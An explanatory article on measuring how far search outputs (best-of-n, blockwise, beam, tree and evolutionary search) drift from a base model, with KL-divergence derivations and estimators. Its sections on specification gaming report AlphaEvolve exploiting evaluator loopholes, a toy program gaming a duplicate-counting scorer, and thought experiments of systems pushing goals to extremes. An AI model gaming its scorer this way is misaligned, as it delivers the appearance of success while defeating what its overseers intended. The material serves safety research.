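# Measuring how far tree, beam and evolutionary search outputs drift from a base model

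## What does it mean for a search output to drift from its base model?

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). To produce an answer, software samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. That distribution is the base model, which some papers call the reference policy.

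Many applications do more than draw one answer from the base model. They add a scorer, which gives each answer a number, and a search procedure, which looks for an answer with a high number. The scorer can be a second neural network that predicts human preferences, a set of unit tests, or a few lines of code that measure something. It is almost always a proxy, because people want a good summary or a sound design and the scorer computes something that usually goes along with that. Search changes how often each answer comes out, and *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between reward and this drift from the base model. A formula gives the size of the drift for the simplest kind of search. The other kinds have no such formula, so researchers have proposed several measures for them.

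### Five ways of searching

One task can illustrate all the methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses it to introduce AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical constructions. The aim is to find a graph (points joined by edges) on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no closed loop of three or four edges. The best solution, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges. Suppose the prompt asks the model for a Python program that prints such a graph, and the scorer runs the program, counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden loop.

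Best-of-n draws n complete programs independently from the base model, runs them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The remaining methods are all sequential searches, in which later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones.

Blockwise best-of-k builds a program in blocks of, say, 16 tokens. At each step it draws k candidate blocks and appends the one with the highest score. An unfinished program cannot run, so the method needs another way to score fragments. Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict the average final score a partial answer would get if the base model completed it. If one block is as long as the whole answer, the method is the same as best-of-k, as *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

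Beam search with a beam of width b extends each of b partial programs in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps the best b, so a partial program ranked second at one step can still win later. The scorer can be the language model itself, prompted for a grade, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of the field. An older version, used in machine translation, ranks partial outputs by the model's own probability, which moves the final output toward text that was already likely.

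Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose nodes are partial programs and returns many times to the promising parts. In each round, the software starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every fork, it picks the branch with the highest total of average score so far plus a bonus for being rarely visited. At the end of the path, it draws new continuations from the model. It then completes the program in a trial run (a rollout), scores the result and updates the average of every node on the path. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 64 rollouts as typical for code.

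Evolutionary program search works on whole programs. It starts with a database of a few simple ones. In each round, the software picks some of the better-scoring programs, asks the model for a modified version, runs and scores the new program, and stores it, deleting weak entries when the database is full. A search often runs for thousands of rounds. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the prompt in each round contains a description of the task and one or more earlier programs with their scores. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single request for a new program with a persistent agent that designs and runs experiments on the candidate between evaluations.

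The base model is harder to define when a search prompts the model again with surviving programs. The last program in a lineage may be an ordinary response to the prompt that produced it, because that prompt contains a near-identical parent, but an almost impossible response to the original prompt. The base model for such a run is the distribution over answers to the original prompt, so drift should be measured against that distribution.

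### The basic quantities, worked on three answers

Suppose the base model can give only three answers. Program A has probability 0.6 and prints a correct but sparse graph. Program B has probability 0.3 and prints a denser one. Program C has probability 0.1 and prints the same edge many times, and a careless scorer counts every copy. The search optimizes a proxy score, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. People check the result with a gold score, which is a better measure of what they wanted. Someone who looks at the three graphs gives them gold scores of 1, 2 and 0. The term "gold score" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold" scoring model in place of human judges because human labels cost too much. A gold score can also miss what people intended.

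Best-of-4 returns C unless all four draws miss it, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. It returns A only if all four draws are A, with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.130, and B takes the remaining 0.526. The density ratio is the search's probability of an answer divided by the base model's: 0.22 for A, 1.75 for B and 3.44 for C. The largest of these, 3.44, is the largest factor by which the search makes anything more likely. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the search's outputs. If q is the search's distribution and p the base model's,

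KL = Σ q(y) · ln [ q(y) / p(y) ].

For best-of-4 the three terms are −0.199, 0.296 and 0.425, and they add up to 0.52 nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The same arithmetic for other values of n gives this table:

| Procedure | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
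| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.83 | 1.26 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 2.21 | 1.18 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.81 | 0.37 |

The gold score improves a little at n = 2 and then falls, while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. If C had been a legitimate program with a gold score of 3, the gold score would keep rising too, and the KL divergence would not change. The definition of KL divergence doesn't include the gold score, so any connection between the two has to be established empirically.

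The surprisal of a single output is minus the logarithm of the base model's probability for it, which is 0.51 nats for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. Long answers have a large surprisal simply because they contain many tokens, so people often divide by the length. Perplexity is the exponential of this average surprisal per token. For the same overall probability, C has a perplexity of 1.26 if it is ten tokens long and 3.16 if it is two tokens long.

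Some of these quantities are much easier to compute than others. Surprisal needs only p, which can be computed by running the finished text through the base model once. KL divergence and the density ratio also need q, which is hard to compute for tree search because an enormous number of search histories can produce the same program, and each contributes to q. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its draws are independent.

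### Specification failure, edge instantiation and Goodhart's law

Program C is an example of a specification failure, an output that scores well on the stated goal but fails the intended one. This behaviour is often called specification gaming, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes as following the letter of the instructions but not the intent. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was replacing a global condition with a discrete check. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer tests it at only finitely many points, a function that goes negative between those points can still pass. *ThetaEvolve* lists manually designing an "unhackable evaluator" as the first step of the procedure.

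Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an undated entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a more specific idea, a hypothesis it credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among others. For most goals people might give an advanced AI system, the hypothesis goes, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space that looks like a weird extreme to the people who wrote the goal. In the standard example, a system with the goal of producing as many smiling faces as possible makes each face as small as it can and fills space with molecular smileys. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general mechanism, which is that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. Maximization selects for odd readings of the goal, which ambiguity alone would produce only occasionally and at random.

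Much of the Arbital entry concerns why patches fail. Someone asks a system to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because the score increases with the amount of water. If it is banned from moving more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to do the carrying. If the score stops rising at four buckets, it still has a reason to add a thousand spare buckets, since they raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even a system that settles for a good-enough plan overall can produce an extreme result if any one stage maximizes something. These are thought experiments about systems far more capable than present ones, and Arbital holds that the problem is much less severe for weaker systems. But the argument about a single maximizing stage applies to AlphaEvolve, which usually evolves programs that themselves search, each with a time budget of perhaps 100 seconds in which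 it may try millions of constructions. The base model's probability for the text of such a program carries little information about how strongly the program's own search optimized.

The broader statistical setting is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four effects:

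- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the proxy was a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases or because the relation itself changes there.
- Causal: an intervention on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
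- Adversarial: another agent, with a goal of its own, exploits the choice of proxy.

Regressional and extremal effects arise from selection alone, so every search that picks outputs by score is exposed to them, but their consequences differ. To illustrate the regressional effect, suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent, mean-zero noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A formula that Gao and colleagues prove then implies that an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is, in expectation, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, but more search never lowers the expected gold score. This result depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a long tail, optimizing the measure can make the goal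 worse. Gao and colleagues observed gold scores that rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. Edge instantiation resembles the extremal effect at its strongest, when the search reaches the optimum.

### Why people hoped that distance would serve as a warning

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal effects especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply, often with little or no warning. Distance from the base model looked like a way to get such a warning. A scoring network such as those of Gao and colleagues learns from comparisons between answers that the initial model wrote, so it is most reliable where that model puts most of its probability. Optimization moves samples out of this region. In Gao and colleagues' example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the scorer keeps rewarding length well past the point where it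 helps.

Researchers commonly follow this reasoning. Mudgal and colleagues report KL divergence as a stand-in for overoptimization and limit their comparisons to values below 10 nats because they expect significant overfitting above that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formalizes the practice as maximizing the expected proxy score subject to a KL budget K. As K increases, the expected gold score at first grows roughly like √K, then declines beyond some K*.

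The reasoning is weaker for a hand-written scorer. An edge counter that accepts duplicates was never trained, so search can't push outputs away from its training data. It scores program C wrongly from the start, and the base model produces C one time in ten without any search. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. Some changes to a model's outputs raise the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and left beam search to future work.

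"Drift" can mean three things. The first is a change in the distribution of outputs, which KL divergence and the density ratio measure. This is a property of the search procedure and shows up only over many runs. The second is a single output that is unlikely under the base model, for which surprisal or perplexity is the natural measure. The third is an output that scores unusually high compared with ordinary samples from the base model.

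The toy example shows how these differ. A single plain draw from the base model may return C, which has the highest surprisal and the highest proxy score, even though the distribution has not changed. A procedure that always returns A, the most probable answer, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, almost the same as best-of-4, but it never produces the defective program, which best-of-4 produces in a third of runs. If A had the top score instead of C, best-of-4 would return A 97% of the time, so a high score would come with a low surprisal.

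The extremity in edge instantiation is distinct from these senses of drift. It concerns features of the solution that the goal left unconstrained, such as the size of the smiling faces, and a base model may give such a solution a very low or a fairly high probability. For example, a programmer's shortcut that is common in the training data could be a specification failure and still have low surprisal. This raises the question of whether any measure of drift, in any sense, tracks this kind of extremity closely enough to show when a badly specified goal is about to go wrong.

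## Why does best-of-n have a formula, and how exact is it?

For best-of-n, researchers usually compute the KL divergence from the number of samples alone:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

This expression depends only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the scorer, so an experimenter can calculate the drift without estimating any probabilities. Hilton and Gao discussed it in 2022 in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to place their best-of-n results on a KL axis.

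### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, an answer's quantile u is the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher. An answer with a median score has a u near 0.5, and one in the top thousandth has a u above 0.999. We assume for now that no two answers share a score and that each answer has a negligible probability. The quantile of a random answer from the base model is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the answers lie in the bottom tenth whatever their scores are.

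Best-of-n therefore amounts to drawing n uniform numbers and keeping the largest. The largest is below u only if all n are below u, and since the draws are independent, this has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base model's density is 1 everywhere on this scale, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the best-of-n density to the base model's. With n = 4, an answer of median score becomes half as likely as under the base model (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and an answer at the top becomes four times as likely. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the same result for whole answers, where the best-of-n density is the base model's density multiplied by n and by the score quantile to the power n−1.

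Putting this ratio into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du.

The remaining integrand has the antiderivative uⁿ·ln u − uⁿ/n, which is 0 at u = 0 and −1/n at u = 1, so the integral is −1/n and the formula follows.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Because of the logarithm, doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. OpenAI considers this slow growth the main limitation of best-of-n. In its summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that point.

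The two terms have a simple interpretation. If a search keeps drawing until an answer lands in some chosen set, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. If the set is the top 1/n of answers, the divergence is ln n. Best-of-n doesn't always return an answer from the top 1/n. For large n, about 37% of runs contain no such answer, and the divergence is about one nat lower.

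### When the formula overstates the divergence

A real model's answers have non-negligible probabilities, and for some prompts a single answer has most of the probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound in this case, although many earlier papers had treated it as an equality. Later work, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), cites it as a bound.

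Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the output settles on the better answer. That answer's probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The last column below gives an estimator Beirami and colleagues propose as a replacement.

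| n | Formula (nats) | True KL divergence | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The quantile picture explains the error. An answer with probability 0.5 occupies half of the scale from 0 to 1. If an answer occupies the stretch from a to b, best-of-n returns it with probability exactly bⁿ − aⁿ. The derivation above allowed the density ratio to rise steadily along the stretch, but a single answer has a single ratio, the average over its stretch, and this averaging can only lower the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound from the data-processing inequality, a general theorem that passing two random quantities through the same operation can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. It also shows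 that equality holds when there are infinitely many possible answers, each with its own score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

The graph-writing example with programs A, B and C shows the same thing. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats, but the true divergence is 2.30 because the search almost always returns C, which has a probability of 0.1 under the base model.

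Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is small. For example, if no answer is more likely than one in a trillion, the error is at most two millionths of a nat at n = 1,000 and under 0.01 nats at n = 60,000. Gui and colleagues think the error is usually small, because a language model can produce a vast number of responses, each with a low probability. That seems right for a page of prose or a long program sampled at ordinary settings.

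The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 10,000 equally likely answers, n²δ equals 1 at n = 100, yet the formula stays accurate until n becomes comparable to 10,000. Once n is well past the point where the samples reliably include the best answer, the gap between the formula and the true value grows without limit, roughly as log(np), where p is that answer's probability.

Tied scores are a separate source of error, and for code they may matter more. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two answers have the same score. Mroueh's proof allows ties, and the formula remains an upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose a scorer reports only whether a program passes its tests, and half of the base model's programs pass. If the software breaks ties at random, best-of-n changes the balance between passing and failing programs but keeps the relative probabilities within each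 group the same. The true divergence is then exactly that of the two-answer example and never exceeds 0.69 nats, even if the model never writes the same program twice.

When the best answer is rare, the true divergence can level off and then climb again. One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five possible answers. The best has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the other four share the rest equally. The true divergence rises to about 1.4 nats (ln 4) and stays there while n grows into the hundreds, because the search keeps returning the second-best answer. Around n = 10,000 the best answer starts to appear, and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. If that answer exploited a faulty scorer, the plateau would give no sign of it. The formula rises smoothly throughout, so it misses both the plateau and the second climb.

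### Estimating the true value

The estimator needs only ε, the base model's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned:

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] · ln( [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] / ε ).

The expression assumes that the returned answer is the best one the model can give. The chance that at least one of n draws produces it is 1−(1−ε)ⁿ, and the second half of the expression is that answer's contribution to the KL divergence. The first half applies the smooth derivation to everything that ranks lower. The result reduces to the old formula when ε is tiny, and is close to ln(1/ε), a ceiling that the old formula lacks, when ε and n are both large.

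If ε is the probability of the top-scoring answer, d(ε) is provably an upper bound on the KL divergence. In practice nobody knows which answer that is, so Beirami and colleagues use the probability of the answer that best-of-n returned and average the result over runs. They conjecture that this average is also an upper bound. They have not proved it, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, and its standard deviation is at most ln n, so a modest number of runs is usually enough. It varies most in cases like the rare top answer, where ε depends heavily on whether that answer was sampled.

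They also tested the new estimate on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using four prompts they call cherry-picked. One experiment scored responses by the model's own log-probability and another by brevity. For prompts with little variety in the responses, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at about n = 20, while the new estimate was close to a tighter upper bound. But the new estimate does not correct for ties. A passing program of 300 tokens has a tiny ε, so d(ε) returns the old formula even when half of all programs pass. For a pass/fail scorer, the right value to use for ε is the pass rate.

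### Other divergences, and a limit on the density ratio

KL divergence belongs to the f-divergences, a large family of measures that reduce the density ratio to a single number by averaging a convex function f of it over the base model's answers. For KL divergence, f(x) = x·ln x. Mroueh shows that the same argument bounds every f-divergence for best-of-n. The bound comes from replacing the ratio with n·uⁿ⁻¹ and integrating f over u from 0 to 1. The table gives his bounds and their values for two choices of n.

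| Divergence | Bound for best-of-n | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | ln n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| KL with the two distributions swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 12.2 | 992 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 | 499 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n−1)²/(n+1) | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Rényi, order 2 | ln( n²/(2n−1) ) | 2.11 | 6.22 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, and it can't exceed 1. It already reaches 0.78 at n = 16, so it hardly distinguishes one large search from another. The swapped KL divergence grows almost in proportion to n because it averages over the base model's answers, and best-of-n makes the low-scoring ones extremely rare. An experimenter could report the same best-of-1,000 run as 6 or 992 nats from the base model, depending on the direction of the KL divergence.

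The Rényi divergences connect KL divergence to the largest density ratio. With q for the search's distribution and p for the base model's, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = 1/(α−1) · ln Σ p(y) · [ q(y)/p(y) ]^α.

A Rényi divergence of higher order α gives more weight to the answers that the search boosts most. The divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as α goes to infinity. Mroueh's general bound for best-of-n is 1/(α−1) · ln( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ), which tends to ln n for large α, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model.

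A shorter argument gives the same limit. Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of its n draws produced it. If the base model's probability for the answer is p, the chance of that is 1−(1−p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. This holds for any scorer or other rule for choosing among the draws, even with ties or a discrete set of answers. For example, if the base model writes a program once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it in at most one in a thousand runs. The same limit applies to harmful answers and good ones. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this for individual answers, because it is an average and can be small even when a few of the ratios are very large.

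### Why the scorer and the task drop out

Turning scores into quantiles keeps only their order, so it makes no difference whether the answers are summaries or graph programs, or whether the top score is 3 or 3 million. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through a case in which the "answers" are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and larger numbers score higher. Each answer is then its own quantile, and the best-of-n output has density n·yⁿ⁻¹. Every other task reduces to this one if scores are unique and each answer is individually unlikely.

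The same reasoning gives the win rate, which is the chance that a best-of-n answer outscores a single plain draw. The n candidates and the plain draw are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Gui and colleagues compared this with the highest win rate that any distribution could achieve at the same KL divergence. The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point, so best-of-n is close to optimal for its KL divergence when measured by the scorer's own ranking.

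How far the average score rises depends on the scorer. Mroueh proves that if the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ·√(2·KL). For n = 1,000, this limit is 3.4σ, and the actual rise for normally distributed scores is about 3.2σ. Heavier tails allow a larger rise for the same divergence.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence given by the formula depends only on the number of samples, which limits its use as a warning. For example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats whether an expert carefully ranks every program or a scorer gives each one a fixed but meaningless number computed from its characters.

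The result also requires the software to select strictly by rank. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that draws n answers and picks one at random with weights proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but alters these weights, so the drift of the soft version depends on the scale of the scores. Noise in the scorer also affects the drift. If a judge gave every draw a fresh random score, the selection would not depend on the text and the true divergence would be zero for any n. With an inconsistent judge, such as a language model that grades the same answer differently on different occasions, the divergence falls between zero and the formula's value.

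### What sequential search changes

The derivation relies on three properties of best-of-n. The draws are independent, which gives the probability uⁿ. Selection happens once, among finished answers. The proposal distribution is fixed, meaning every token is sampled from the base model's probabilities given the original prompt and the text so far.

The number of draws need not be fixed. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which samples complete answers until one reaches a threshold score. If a fraction w of the base model's answers reach it, each of those becomes exactly 1/w times as likely and the rest are never returned, so the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/w). For example, if one program in a thousand passes its tests, sampling until one passes gives a divergence of 6.9 nats. The divergence can also be estimated without knowing w. If the first success comes on draw M, the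 sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. Success on the tenth draw gives 2.83 nats, and the average over many runs converges on the true value.

The sequential methods each lose at least one of the three properties.

| Method | Independent draws | Single selection | Fixed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blockwise best-of-k | Only within a block | No | Yes |
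| Beam search | No | No | Only if it samples its extensions |
| Monte Carlo tree search | No | No | Only if the prompt stays the same |
| Evolutionary search | No | No | No |

Blockwise best-of-k is the closest of these methods to ordinary best-of-n. Within a block, its k candidates are independent draws from the base model's continuation of the text so far, but it selects again at every block, and the effects multiply. Suppose an answer has two halves, each with a probability of 0.01, and the scorer ranks each half above every alternative. Best-of-10 on whole answers returns it in about 0.1% of runs, a density ratio of 10. Choosing the best of ten first halves and then the best of ten second halves generates the same amount of text but returns it in 0.91% of runs, a ratio of 91. The ratio can exceed n because the search can assemble an answer that none of ten complete draws would have contained.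 The KL divergence also accumulates over blocks, but Beirami and colleagues can still bound it by adding up the formula block by block. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* finds a related difference in a simplified model with independent symbols and additive scores. For the same n, selecting each symbol separately performs very differently from selecting once among whole sequences, which becomes inefficient as sequences get longer.

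In beam search, candidates that extend the same partial program share its text, so they aren't independent draws. Extensions of a single high-scoring partial program can fill the whole beam. Versions that list the most probable next tokens instead of sampling them also don't draw candidates from a fixed proposal distribution.

In Monte Carlo tree search, the starting point of each rollout depends on earlier scores. The quantiles of successive rollouts are therefore neither independent nor uniform, so uⁿ is not the probability that all n fall below u. Some versions also add feedback on failed attempts to the prompt, which changes the proposal distribution.

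Evolutionary search changes the sampling distribution in every round, because the parent programs in the prompt change. The number of programs generated therefore doesn't bound the density ratio. A thousand evolved candidates may include one that even a billion independent draws would be very unlikely to produce.

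## How can KL divergence be estimated for tree, beam and evolutionary search?

The obstacle to computing the KL divergence of a sequential search is q(y), the probability that the search returns a given output y. It is a sum over every history that could end in y, where a history h records all the candidates the software drew, their scores and its choices:

q(y) = Σ_h q(h, y).

Even best-of-4 on the three-answer example has many histories. Four draws can come out in 81 different orders, and 65 of those contain program C and so end with it. The expression 1 − 0.9⁴ adds up all 65 at once because the draws are independent. In a sequential search each choice changes what the software draws next, and the sum has no such shortcut.

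Counting outputs doesn't help either when they are long, because the same program of several hundred tokens may never appear twice. It would work with three possible answers, since someone could run the search a thousand times and estimate q from the frequencies. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that computing KL divergence exactly is hard even for some very simple language models, so practitioners use sampling. Sampling alone is enough when the search's probabilities are known. For other searches, most available methods give a bound on the divergence.

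### Searches with known next-token probabilities

A few guided samplers compute an explicit distribution for every token. In the tokenwise version of controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token by e^(λV), where V is the predicted final score after that token and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The sampler rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws the next token from them. Only one sequence of token choices can produce a given output, so q(y) is the product of the adjusted token probabilities.

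For such a sampler, the plain Monte Carlo estimate of the KL divergence is the average of ln[q(y)/p(y)] over a batch of sampled outputs. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, but it can be noisy. In the three-answer example, a best-of-4 run that returns A contributes −1.53 nats, although a KL divergence can never be negative. The standard deviation of a single term is 0.85 nats, larger than the divergence of 0.52 nats, so the standard error is still almost 0.09 nats after 100 runs.

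Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with a classical technique, Rao-Blackwellization. The plain estimate uses only the sampled tokens. Their estimator keeps the sampled text as context, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then sums these values across positions. They prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. It also can't be negative, because every term is a KL divergence. It adds little computation, since the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary before sampling one.

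The test compared a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews with a copy fine-tuned to write positive ones. With 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt, both estimators gave 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the new estimator. The new estimator therefore has about half the variance and reaches the same precision with roughly half as many samples.

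A popular alternative adds the term p(y)/q(y) − 1, which averages zero and keeps every estimate non-negative. It did much worse, giving 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the instability to negative reviews that were likely under the original model but that the fine-tuned model almost never generated, which makes p/q enormous. A strong search makes low-scoring outputs extremely rare, so it would probably cause the same problem.

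Neither estimator applies to most searches. In blockwise best-of-16, the probability of a given next token is the chance that the block selected from 16 samples begins with that token. Computing it exactly would require going through every possible block. Tree search has the same problem at greater depth, because the choice of the next step depends on what the search found further down the tree.

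### Blockwise search

Each step of blockwise best-of-k is a small best-of-k problem, and for best-of-k the formula ln k − (k−1)/k is a proven upper bound. Beirami and colleagues extend the bound to whole answers with the chain rule. Suppose an answer consists of blocks z₁, z₂ and so on. Its probability, under the search or under the base model, is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum:

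ln[ q(y)/p(y) ] = Σ_t ln[ q(z_t | earlier blocks) / p(z_t | earlier blocks) ].

Now fix the text before block t and average the t-th term over the blocks the search might choose there. The result is the KL divergence between best-of-k and a single draw for that one block, which is at most ln k − (k−1)/k whatever the earlier text was. Every block that the search writes adds one such term, so

KL ≤ (expected number of blocks) × ( ln k − (k−1)/k ).

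The expectation is over the search's own outputs, which may be longer than the base model's if the scorer favours length. The proof works for any way of scoring partial answers. Beirami and colleagues offer the intuition that a blockwise search effectively compares an exponentially large number of complete answers, so its KL divergence should grow in proportion to the number of blocks.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* applied this bound, saying that there is "no straightforward way" to evaluate the KL divergence of blockwise methods. Its search is designed to raise the lower of two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model was a small version of Google's Gemma 2, and responses were up to 256 tokens long.

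| k | Upper bound, 16-token blocks (nats) | Worst-case score | Upper bound, 256-token blocks (nats) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

These figures are ceilings, not estimates, and depend only on k and the number of blocks. Dividing the 16-token figures by the formula's value for one block gives about 15 blocks per response in every row. A rival search in the same experiments, which gave both scores equal weight, had a ceiling of 28.1 nats at k = 16 and a worst-case score of 1.12. The difference between 27.7 and 28.1 reflects response length and doesn't show which search moved further from the base model. The values in the 256-token column imply 1.6 blocks per response, but a response capped at 256 tokens should fit into one block, and the ceiling at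 k = 16 would then be 1.8 nats.

The true divergence could be far below the upper bound. The chain rule is exact, so if the scorer is deterministic, the whole gap comes from repeated candidates and tied scores within blocks. Suppose one continuation, such as a stock opening phrase, has a probability of 0.9 and also scores best. Best-of-16 then almost always returns it, and that block contributes ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, while the formula adds 1.8.

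Mudgal and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence and find that shorter blocks give a worse trade-off. But the KL values for blockwise search in those plots are upper bounds, and shorter blocks probably make the bound looser, since a short stretch of text is more likely to repeat. Some of the apparent disadvantage may come from the bound. The robust decoding paper infers that larger blocks keep the search closer to the base model because their upper bound on KL divergence is smaller. That is plausible, but a smaller upper bound doesn't establish it.

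The proof also suggests a way to estimate the divergence instead of bounding it. At each block, let a be the share of the base model's continuations that score below the chosen one, and b the share that score no higher. With ties broken at random, best-of-k multiplies the probability of the chosen block by exactly

(bᵏ − aᵏ) / (b − a),

which becomes k·bᵏ⁻¹ when ties and repeats are negligible. An experimenter could draw a few hundred fresh continuations at each block, score them to estimate a and b, and add up the logarithms along the answer. This is a derivation from the best-of-n probabilities, not a tested method. The logarithm of an estimated share introduces some bias, and the extra draws could easily cost more than the search.

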